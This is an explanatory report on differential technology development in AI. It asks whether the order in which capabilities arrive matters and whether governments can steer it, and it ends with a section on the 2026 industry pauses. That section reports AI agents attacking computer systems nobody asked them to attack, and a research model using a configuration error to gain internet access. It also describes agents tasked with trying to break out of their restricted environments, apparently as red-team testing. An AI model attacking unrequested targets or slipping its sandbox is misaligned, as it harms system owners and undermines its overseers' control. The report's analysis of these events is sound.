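# Whether the Order in Which AI Capabilities Arrive Matters, and Whether Governments Can Steer It

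## The question and where it comes from

Some writers on AI policy believe that the order in which AI systems gain new abilities can matter as much as which abilities they gain. A few add that governments can influence that order, and that the United States is better placed to do so than anyone else. The idea is part of a literature on the timing of technologies that predates today's AI systems. The most familiar example now comes from computer security.

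Large programs usually contain flaws, and some of these let an outsider take control of a machine or read the data on it. An AI system that can find such flaws is useful to the people who maintain a program, who can write a repair (a patch) and send it to users. It is just as useful to criminals, who can write code that exploits the flaws. If maintainers get the system a year before criminals do, they can search the programs that hospitals, banks and power companies run and patch many of the easier flaws before criminals have the system too. If criminals get it a year earlier, they can spend that year inside machines whose owners do not know the flaws exist. Both groups eventually have the same system, but the amount of damage done in the meantime depends heavily on who gets it first.

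*Preparing for Launch* (Fist, Burga and Hwang, 2025), an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, uses this pair and adds a real case. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for security flaws, found one in SQLite, a widely used open-source database program. According to IFP, only attackers had known of the flaw, and they were close to using it. The case is less tidy than the story above because attackers found the flaw before Big Sleep did, and defenders still came out ahead because it was patched before the attack. One flaw is also weak evidence of how such contests usually go.

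### Three claims

The view combines three claims: that the order in which capabilities arrive affects outcomes, that people can change that order, and that governments are able and fit to change it. In this report, a capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability. The level is needed because a system may find 1% of the flaws in software years before it finds most of them, so "finds flaws in software" has no single arrival date.

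The order in which AI capabilities arrive could affect outcomes even if nobody can change it. In *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter on using some technologies to reduce the harm from others, Anders Sandberg points out that many inventions depend on earlier ones. Telescopes required clear glass, and Emanuel Swedenborg observed in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. No policy could have produced the aeroplane before such a motor existed. Similarly, if patching software flaws and exploiting them draw on the same underlying skill in reading code, a single training run may give a model both abilities, even if everyone would prefer patching to come first.

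Sandberg thinks only some technologies arrive in such fixed sequences. Many develop slowly and independently of each other, and some go unused for a long time after they become possible. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he argues that the opposite order would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World. The example is better evidence that order affects outcomes than that people can choose it, because nobody in the fifteenth century could have known to arrange a different order.

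People might also be able to change the order even if governments cannot. A company that finds that its new model can exploit software flaws may delay its release for three months and let software maintainers use it in the meantime. A government that wants the same delay has to learn that the capability exists, find a legal power that covers it and act within weeks. Even a government that can change the order may not be fit to choose it. A state that runs its own hacking operations has a reason to leave some flaws unrepaired, and it might use a delay to attack others while its own citizens wait for patches.

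One difficulty is that people disagree about which technologies are protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) gives the example of the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed. Although the shield looks purely defensive, many analysts argued that a country behind it would be more likely to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. A protective capability is one whose main effect is to prevent or limit harm from another technology, and judging by Nielsen's example, this effect can depend on who holds the capability. Anyone who wants protective capabilities to arrive first has to decide in advance which ones qualify, and a government would be deciding for everyone else.

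### Four dates for one capability

Even where people agree on what protects, "protection arrives first" has no definite meaning until somebody says to whom it arrives. A capability reaches different people at different times, and at least four dates matter:

- the date on which a developer's staff first see it in the laboratory
- the date on which the developer gives it to selected users, such as software maintainers (a practice known as staged access)
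- the date on which anyone can buy it
- the date on which an open-weight model matches it

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that sells access to a model on its own machines can refuse a customer, watch for misuse and withdraw the product. Nobody has that control over a model that thousands of people have already copied. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, still limits what those people can do, and it comes mainly from specialised chips.

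The order in which two capabilities arrived can depend on which of the four dates we compare. The table below illustrates this with invented dates for two capabilities, writing working attacks on software and writing sound repairs.

| | Seen in a laboratory | Given to selected users | On general sale | Matched by an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks | January | May | September | March, next year |
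| Writing repairs | March | April | June | June, next year |
| Earlier of the two | Attacks | Repairs | Repairs | Attacks |

A company could say that repairs came first and a critic could say that attacks did, and both could be right if they were using different dates. Which date matters most depends on the danger. For ordinary criminals, it is the date of general sale, or the open-weight date if the seller screens its customers well. The laboratory date matters if a foreign intelligence service steals the model or the developer loses control of it during testing.

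The security example has a related ambiguity. "Defenders first" can mean that AI learns to repair before it learns to attack, which is an order between two capabilities. It can also mean that maintainers get a model before criminals do, which is an order between two groups receiving the same capability. A developer can arrange the order between groups by choosing its customers, even when it cannot control what its models learn first.

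The dates define two intervals. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability first being seen in a leading model and its becoming widely available. In the table, the buffer for attacks is eight months if general sale counts as wide availability, and fourteen if only the open-weight date counts. IFP describes the buffer as time to build tools, infrastructure and policies, given early warning from tests and from developers' internal use of new models. The exposure period is the time between a harmful capability reaching people who would misuse it and protection against it being in place. Protection that is on sale but not yet installed does not count. If criminals can buy the attacking model in September and hospitals finish installing the repairs in December, the exposure period is three months, even though the repairing model went on sale in June.

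How much a few months matter depends on how fast leading models improve. IFP wrote in August 2025 that the models' performance relative to people in coding, mathematics, tool use and scientific analysis had been rising exponentially. Suppose the length of task a leading model can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. That length would then quadruple over the eight-month buffer in the table.

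AI capabilities arrive in an order only because AI improves unevenly. Researchers call this unevenness, with AI far ahead in some fields and behind in others, the jagged frontier. IFP expects the fastest progress in fields where a model can take in most of the knowledge as text or data, people can check solutions quickly, and new results go into use without delay. Much of programming meets all three conditions, but particle physics does not, because its data come from slow and expensive experiments.

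The order in which harms appear can also depend on things other than AI's capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post about a widely read scenario of AI development, predicts that AI will frighten people with hacking before it frightens them with bioterrorism. One reason is the jagged frontier, since AI was making especially quick progress at coding. The others are that hacking requires no laboratory supplies and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Those two reasons could hold even if both capabilities reached the public on the same day.

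### Where the idea comes from

In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom saw a difficulty with bans, because a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent, and with the worst technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could still affect the speed of development and "potentially the sequence in which feasible technologies are developed and implemented". Many later writers, including Sandberg, call the strategy differential technology development.

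Nielsen reprints Bostrom's passage in full. Bostrom wrote that people have the power to affect the order, then added in brackets that the extent depends on how we define "we", which leaves open who would do the steering. His example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences "deployed before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers". He was therefore comparing the date when protection is in place with the date when the harmful capability has spread widely. A laboratory can develop the weapon before the defence without breaking this rule, so long as only a few powers have the weapon until the defence is deployed.

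In a section of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* headed "Preferred order of arrival", Bostrom argues that superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, should come before advanced nanotechnology. The same chapter takes up the objection that steering is futile. Bostrom states this objection as a conjecture that, unless research and development effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He replies that when a technology appears, who develops it and in what circumstances would still matter, and that funding can alter all of these. He also remarks that scientists often call it futile to cut research funds but almost never call it futile to raise them, although the reasoning would apply equally to both. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective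 Altruism Forum, collects the relevant passages.

The reply is limited because, if everything possible arrives in the end, changing the order only gains time, which helps only if people use it or if the dangerous interval would otherwise have done lasting harm. Sandberg describes the conjecture as, in a sense, a denial of path dependence, in which early events have a lasting effect on the outcome. He still thinks the order can strongly affect the risks to the world. The two positions are compatible because a society that gets a lethal technology before the protection against it may not survive to develop the rest.

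Fist and colleagues brought the argument to AI policy in August 2025, in the foreword to IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals for science and security. They make all three claims there. They write that AI progress is path-dependent, so the order in which capabilities arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive. Progress also depends on starting conditions such as the supply of training data, so they think a well-aimed intervention could reverse the order of an offensive and a defensive capability. They argue that the United States has both the power and the responsibility to intervene, because it is the most powerful democracy and because it and its allies hold the advantage across much of the AI supply chain.

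Some of these steps are better supported than others. The IFP essay gives no example of anyone reversing the order of two AI capabilities. Its precedents are the Human Genome Project, the rapid development of Covid vaccines and American nuclear weapons policy, and it concedes that general-purpose AI is a different kind of technology from each of these. The step from power to responsibility depends on the political judgement that no other strong democracy could take over if the United States fell behind. A reader could reject that judgement and still accept all of the essay's claims about path dependence.

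Governments have a much smaller place in *The first type of transformative AI?*, which the research group Forethought published in December 2025. Forethought asks in which ways AI will first change the world on a large scale, and compares three hypothetical paths to show that the answer should alter what people prepare for. It considers this question at least as useful for planning as the much more popular question of when advanced AI will arrive, but says it has had far less explicit attention. The paper is about the order of the transformations that result from capabilities, rather than the order of the capabilities themselves. A capability can be on sale for years before enough people adopt it to change an economy or an election, so a fifth date, when the capability comes into wide use, sometimes matters more than the other four.

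Forethought is more tentative than IFP about steering. It suggests that the order "might be pretty malleable" and that investors could speed up some technologies relative to others. It says forecasters should consider, among other things, technical requirements, existing investment, how long adoption takes, and whether technologists and funders will deliberately push one line of work ahead because of its expected effects. Because of that last factor, a forecast of the order has to include a guess about how many people will try to change it and how well they will do.

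## The case for bringing protective and beneficial capabilities forward

People who want protective capabilities to arrive before dangerous ones can slow the dangerous ones down or speed the protective ones up. Sandberg thinks speeding up protection deserves more investigation, partly for political reasons. Researchers usually fight threats to their field's funding but are enthusiastic about new money for something desirable. Speeding up protection also requires less agreement, because a protective project needs only one of many funders to believe in it, while a single developer can defeat a delay by ignoring it.

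### How one technology lowers the risk from another

In 2022 Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues published *Differential technology development*, which they believed was the first academic article to set out the idea comprehensively. Sandberg was one of its five authors, and his chapter draws on it. The paper takes climate policy as its model, because solar and wind power reduce the harm from fossil fuels by replacing them. It describes three ways in which one technology can lower the risk from another:

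- A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. Coded locks on nuclear weapons, which began to reduce the risk of misuse in the 1960s, are an example.
- A defensive technology lowers the risk without changing the risky technology. A software patch does nothing to the attacker's tools, but they stop working on the patched machine.
- A substitute gives people the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

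To use any of these deliberately, somebody has to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are "sometimes viable". Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Delay is harder to arrange, and *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, quotes the 2022 paper's warning that it may be difficult unless one developer, or a few who coordinate, leads the field.

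According to Sandberg, speeding up works best for neglected or simple technologies that build on something that already exists. Solar panels show how much persistence can achieve. Their price has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings would bring it down to roughly a tenth of where it started. A government that buys panels early therefore makes them cheaper for everyone who buys later. Sandbrink and colleagues add that speeding up a technology can still help late in the spread of a harmful one.

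New encryption that resists quantum computers meets most of these conditions. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all of today's encryption, and this threat is foreseeable because it follows from how such a machine works. The replacement encryption addresses the problem directly and spreads as software. AI fits the conditions much less well. Sandberg expects the approach to struggle with general-purpose technologies because their effects are unpredictable and often both good and bad.

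### IFP's argument about AI

IFP treats the generality of AI as a reason to intervene. Since the leading models have so many possible uses, good and bad, a great deal depends on which ones people develop first. As with software flaws, many harmful uses have a protective counterpart. AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help monitor for new pathogens.

IFP argues that nothing guarantees protective capabilities will keep up. Companies have some reason to prevent misuse of their models, but they may invest too little in doing so because much of the harm would fall on other people. Nielsen contrasts this with aviation, where three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year. The Comet never really recovered commercially, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets supply safety well when customers bear an obvious risk,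 but poorly when the risk is slow to appear, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product.

The argument's last step is that changing AI's starting conditions could reverse the order in which two paired capabilities arrive. IFP proposes, for example, making available scientific datasets that sit on hard drives in government agencies and universities.

This step is the least secure, because more data may help both a protective capability and its harmful counterpart. Records of the microbes normally found in a city's sewage would help a detection system but would be of little use to someone designing a virus. A large collection of software flaws and their repairs could teach a model to attack as well as to patch. Data alone therefore seem more likely to change the order in pathogen detection than in software. But defences can be deployed faster in software, where a patch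 can reach millions of machines in days, while vaccines and air-cleaning equipment take much longer. IFP therefore thinks accelerating defence may be enough in cybersecurity, but parts of biology also need restrictions.

### What the projects would do

*The Great Refactor*, by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry in IFP's *Launch Sequence*, proposes using AI to harden critical open-source code on a large scale. Open-source code is free for anyone to use, so one flawed component can end up in thousands of products. The proposal concentrates on memory-safety flaws, where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, giving attackers a way in. Programmers can remove most of these flaws by rewriting the code in a language that checks memory use automatically, but doing this by hand is slow.

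Hardening software by rewriting it can remove a whole class of flaws, including those that nobody has found yet. An ordinary patch closes only one flaw, which defenders have to find before an attacker does. Users still have to install the rewritten version, though, and IFP predicts that slow government procurement will delay installation, so it suggests fixing procurement now, before the AI tools are ready.

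Simon Grimm's proposal, *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, explains how to generate the data that AI would need to detect new outbreaks reliably. It directly applies IFP's point about starting conditions. Most laboratory tests look for a known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as wastewater, so it can pick up a pathogen that nobody was looking for, but recognising that pathogen among the harmless microbes is difficult. Detection gives people more time to distribute masks and develop vaccines, but it cannot stop an outbreak by itself. IFP concedes that even with the extra time, the response may be too slow for the worst pandemics.

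IFP sometimes advises waiting to build a protection. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified, and Patrick Shafto's *Infinity Project* would use AI to apply it to critical processes. IFP says that verifying all critical infrastructure software would be extremely expensive today but might suddenly become affordable as models improve. It would rather pay now for measurements that show when to act and preparations for rapid deployment than spend heavily on work that AI may soon do cheaply.

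Defence-favouring tools have since become a fairly mainstream research goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes them among its priorities for countering cyber misuse, along with faster patching of critical infrastructure. The same list includes monitoring groups of AI agents and testing what openly released models could do if someone retrained them for harm, so better defences are only part of the agenda.

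### Defence without a central controller

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, supports a similar programme but worries more about who would run it. Fortune (2023) described his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023) as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees with technology's enthusiasts that delay does great harm, but he considers AI different enough from other technologies to need unique care. He calls his position d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), adds "democratic" to the list and says that superintelligent AI, built in the wrong way, could bring either doom or an irreversible loss of human power.

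Buterin wants to avoid central control because he thinks a plan to prevent the first of these outcomes can produce the second. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, he complained that both camps in the AI debate had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they would use it wisely. A free patch that anyone can inspect and install gives nobody that kind of power, whereas mass surveillance might prevent some attacks but would give its operators a great deal of power over everyone else. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because they reduce risk, but Nielsen, writing in 2024, expected it to increase risk by default.

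Giving up central control has a drawback, described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). If advanced AI eventually reaches terrorists, threats of retaliation will no longer protect anyone, and society will need a working defence against each kind of weapon of mass destruction. The paper calls this a very strong requirement and is pessimistic about meeting it, although it accepts that accelerating defence could avoid some risks. This objection seems right to us for the worst biological weapons, since defences against other weapons would not stop them. It is weaker against *The Great Refactor*, which would be worth having even if other dangers remained.

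Buterin and IFP also disagree about the role of the state. IFP shares his dislike of centralised control, but it wants the United States to choose a direction, fund it and use export controls to protect its lead. Someone who accepts Buterin's reasons for speeding up defensive technology could still think IFP's plan gives one government too much influence over everyone's technology.

### Tools for better judgement

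Forethought argues for bringing forward AI that helps people forecast, judge evidence and coordinate. In the path it calls "epistemics first", these tools become a normal part of how people find information and make decisions before AI systems can carry out very large tasks on their own. People using the right tools would then understand their strategic situation better than anyone can today. They could avoid major unforced errors, and large-scale deliberation might become feasible.

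Forethought compares this with a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough rapidly produces extremely advanced systems. Governments and companies would then face the hardest problem with roughly the institutions they have now. Forethought considers this path unusually dangerous. If it is likely but not inevitable, speeding up other uses of AI could help the world avoid it.

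Some tools could be useful even if nobody can predict which threat will arrive. Better forecasting, for example, could help people prepare for both a pandemic and a cyberattack, whereas a pathogen detector would help only with the pandemic. Forethought also argues that working on early changes is a good use of present effort, because only people alive before a change can prepare for it, while later problems will probably attract more people and a great deal of AI labour.

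The weakness is that tools people trust for judgement are also well suited to misleading them. Forethought acknowledges that AI built into social platforms and decision-making could manipulate its users, and it wants ways to measure which tools are trustworthy before people depend on them. Better coordination would presumably help criminals and authoritarian governments too. Forethought says it is more confident that the order matters than it is in its tentative answers about what should come first. Its paper contains no trial in which such tools improved real decisions.

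### Whether to count benefits as well as risks

IFP criticises the original idea of differential technology development for addressing only the risks from new technologies and neglecting the benefits of getting good ones sooner. It cites global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of achievable medical technologies that would together save around 3.6 million lives a year. The list includes malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, which most people would not call defences against a dangerous technology. *The Launch Sequence* therefore includes projects such as Maxwell Tabarrok's database of a million peptides (short chains of amino acids), which would be used to train AI to find new antibiotics.

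The criticism is only partly fair to Bostrom, whose 2002 definition includes accelerating beneficial technologies in general, and "especially" those that reduce other hazards. It fits the 2022 paper better, since that paper is about using one technology to reduce the risk from another. But Sandberg and his co-authors offered the approach as one way to generate options, which policymakers would then assess more broadly, and they can consider benefits at that stage. The remaining disagreement is about how much weight benefits should get, which depends largely on how harmful one thinks delay is.

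Counting every benefit makes the advice less specific, because almost any advance benefits somebody. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a reason to worry less about this. In its model, large organisations have technology of level *A* and small ones are *T* years behind, at level *a*. Technology grows at a rate *g* per year, so *a* = *A*/(1+*g*)^*T*. Large organisations turn technology into protection at a rate *s*, and the danger comes from small organisations that turn it into offensive capabilities at a rate *o*. The ratio of protection to offence is then:

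*sA*/(*oa*) = (*s*/*o*)(1+*g*)^*T*

Faster growth raises this ratio even if science produces far more offensive technology than protective technology, because a lag of a fixed number of years is a larger gap in capability when everything is improving faster. If *s* equals *o* and small organisations are ten years behind, the ratio is 1.22 with growth of 2% a year and 1.48 with growth of 4%.

The paper also considers AI that gives small organisations a fraction *x* of the technology they would otherwise lack. If *x* is one half, the two ratios fall to 1.10 and 1.19. If *x* is 1, the small organisations have caught up completely and faster growth has no benefit. Progress in AI could easily raise *g* and *x* together, so we do not treat the model as a case for speeding everything up. The model does suggest that general scientific progress can improve security as long as large, protective organisations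 keep a real lead.

### Can anyone tell which capabilities are protective?

Nielsen's main objection is that people often cannot tell in advance which technologies reduce risk. One of his examples is a nuclear second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. It looks offensive because it lets one country devastate another, but it also looks defensive because its purpose is to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks which it is may depend on the country's institutions, its doctrine on the use of force, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first.

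If a second-strike capability keeps the peace, Reagan's missile shield would have weakened that protection. Two technologies can each look protective alone, yet one can reduce the protection the other gives. A list that labels each technology either protective or dangerous cannot capture this interaction.

People disagree about which technologies are defensive. Nielsen has heard some people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. Views also change over time. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. He wonders how much the classification depends on which danger people are discussing. Even a correct classification may not settle what to fund. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many defensive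 technologies make the status quo harder to change, which is not always good.

One reply is to judge specific uses instead of whole technologies. Nielsen himself accepts that the effect of a current technology is often reasonably clear, and gives flame-retardant building materials as an example. Sandberg observes that people who disagree about a technology's overall value often disagree less about what would make it safer. "AI for computer security" is too broad to classify usefully, but free memory-safe code for hospitals is fairly easy to judge, as is wastewater monitoring that looks for pathogens and does not track individuals.

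We think this reply works for projects that are close to use, but it is much weaker for a general coding model or early basic research, whose eventual uses nobody can list. Early decisions about such work may also have the most influence over what arrives first. The reply therefore supports several of the *Launch Sequence* projects better than the general principle behind them.

Nielsen advises re-evaluating each line of work regularly, using independent assessments from varied sources. A funder can do this with a grant and stop paying if the work starts to look dangerous. Re-evaluation is much less useful after somebody has published a method or released an open-weight model, because the release cannot be undone. Sandberg describes how Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev openly publish his 1960s work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no reason to restrict it.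 American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

Having many funders is also a limited safeguard, because it makes harmful projects more likely to be funded as well as good ones. Suppose five funders decide independently, and each has a 30% chance of recognising a good protective project and a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a protective one. The chance that at least one funds the good project is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, and the chance that at least one funds the harmful project is about 41%. Funders who compared assessments before paying would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a good project might then need to convince several of them instead of one.

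## The case for holding dangerous capabilities back

Speeding up protection helps only if the protection can be ready in time. A new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and extra money speeds up only some of these. A few dangers may have no defence. In such cases, the only way to put protection first is to delay the dangerous capability.

### Dangers without a ready defence

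Bostrom put this argument in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A white ball is a technology that greatly increases human welfare. A black ball is one that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it" (quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*).

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has first left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is much like our own, states have a limited ability to stop people before they act, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and at least a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. One of his examples is a world in which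 anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Accelerating defence would have done little to protect that world, because no defence against thousands of home-made bombs was close to ready.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He repeats his advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, but thinks that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would also require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. That is close to the concentrated power that Buterin wants to avoid. The hypothesis also doesn't help anyone recognise a black ball before somebody draws it, so it is a stronger argument for having some ability to delay technologies than for delaying any particular one.

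### Carlsmith on restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, applies similar reasoning to the danger that people lose control of AI systems far more capable than they are. The protection here is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he names three "security factors" that determine how well a civilisation can handle the problem:

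- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of AI development involves.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer AI development, or hold it back, when safety requires it.

Each is of limited use without the others. A company that discovers that its next model would be uncontrollable gains nothing from knowing this if it cannot stop. If it stops but learns nothing about control, it faces the same danger when it resumes.

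Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, and that if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, they will eventually build something they cannot control. AI systems that do alignment research could shorten the work a great deal, but they would need time too. Carlsmith says that people who admit that some realistic scenarios require restraint, but still oppose it, are in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

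A single company can practise restraint by "burning a lead", which means spending its advantage over competitors on safety work, or by dropping out of the race. Both are simple to start, but a lead is temporary, and the companies still racing continue to create the risk. Carlsmith therefore puts more weight on collective restraint. He is fairly pessimistic about national regulation, but more hopeful about it than about international agreements. An AI regulator could demand evidence of safety without controlling the models itself, just as an aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any. He pictures limits at every new level of capability, with standards that a developer could meet in order to go on, rather than one long pause followed by a return to racing.

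### What exactly to hold back

Slowing all AI development does not by itself change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose AI will be able to write working attacks on software in 18 months and reliable fixes in 24. If everyone works at half speed, attacks arrive after 36 months and fixes after 48. Attacks still come first, and the gap doubles from six months to twelve.

A general slowdown can reverse the order if enough protective work continues at full speed. Suppose a fraction *s* of the repair work depends on new AI models and slows with them. Repairs then take 24(1 + *s*) months, which is less than 36 whenever *s* is below one half. Much of the work to protect a hospital, such as replacing old machines and installing patches, hardly depends on the newest models, though using AI to find the flaws depends on them heavily. Anyone proposing a general slowdown therefore needs to say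 which protective work it would spare.

Holding back a single capability directly changes the order in which capabilities arrive. Aguirre (2025) proposes building narrower tools instead of AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith expects this to sacrifice more of AI's benefits than the proposal's supporters hope, though he agrees that restraint can include choosing what to build as well as how fast to build it.

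Another approach is to stop before a named threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "tripwires", capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks and so require strong and possibly costly protections. For example, a developer might promise that if its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will not train a stronger one until it can prevent theft and misuse. Under this promise, protections come before the stronger model, provided that tests detect the capability in time. Carnegie Endowment observed that most tripwires had come from AI companies, which had explained little about how they chose them.

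A threshold could do more harm than good if the tests behind it are weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes an essay by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. This is a serious objection to relying on thresholds alone. It applies less to a general slowdown, which does not require anyone to identify the dangerous capability in advance.

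### The pauses of 2026

Many people who accept these arguments have still assumed that nobody would ever slow down. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people worried about AI tended to dismiss the possibility before thinking about it. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds a surprisingly varied record of delay, including for technologies that contemporaries thought strategically promising and nearly inevitable. It also says that historians probably undercount such cases, because technologies nobody deployed are hard to study. It does not claim that restraint would be easy or wise for AI.

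In 2026 some leading developers began to ask for a slower pace. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted the phrase in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if spent on alignment.

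OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. Musk's approach would delay public release but not development in the lab. It could keep a capability from criminals for longer, but it would not help with a system that escapes during testing.

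OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then repaired the flaws the agents found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, and could have let attackers run their own code. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions.

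This is a small real-world example of protective work speeding up while frontier training stopped. It also shows how much outsiders have to take on trust. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the company's repairs.

Anthropic's delay was longer, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027 for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted to secure the model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期*, from the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026), Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly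 from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models, and was moving more than a hundred others. Small-scale internal research continued.

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before its shares began trading. The post accepts that something probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn.

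Six weeks is also short given how fast AI is improving. According to the same post, METR estimated in November that capability on well-specified tasks inside Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, the other 46 weeks at double speed would equal 92 weeks of progress at the old rate.

Other events of 2026 suggest that the companies' restraint has limits. In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs at each level of capability. It dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected the September call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".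 China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei asked for legislation at the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes letting authorities block a model that reaches a given capability without matching safeguards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. These rules would hold back particular capabilities or uses, so they would affect the order in which capabilities arrive more directly than a general slowdown would. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version of the wait, with an exemption for safety and security research.

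Critics said the plan was not cautious enough. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI liked many of the proposals but noted that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted, in October, would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive regulation.

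The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop its most important training for days or weeks and put the time to use, but weak evidence that anyone could get the year or two Amodei hopes for. Both companies chose when to stop and resume, and no government forced either to do so.

### If rivals do not wait

A company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Amodei says that six weeks is a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, so that it does not overtake the United States if American companies slow down.

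Whether rivals would race regardless depends partly on what they expect of each other. Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries. If the first builds superintelligence alone, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise it leads the world. If its competitor gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the competitor leads. If both go slowly, the chance falls to 10%, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere between what the two countries want.

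A country should race if it expects its competitor to race, but waiting can be better if it expects the competitor to wait. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, leading the world has a value of 1, a world led by the competitor has a value of *v*, and the shared outcome is halfway between the last two. Racing alone is then worth 0.5, and waiting together is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Waiting is better whenever *v* is above about 0.11, so racing against a competitor that waits makes sense only if the country considers the competitor's victory almost as bad as extinction.

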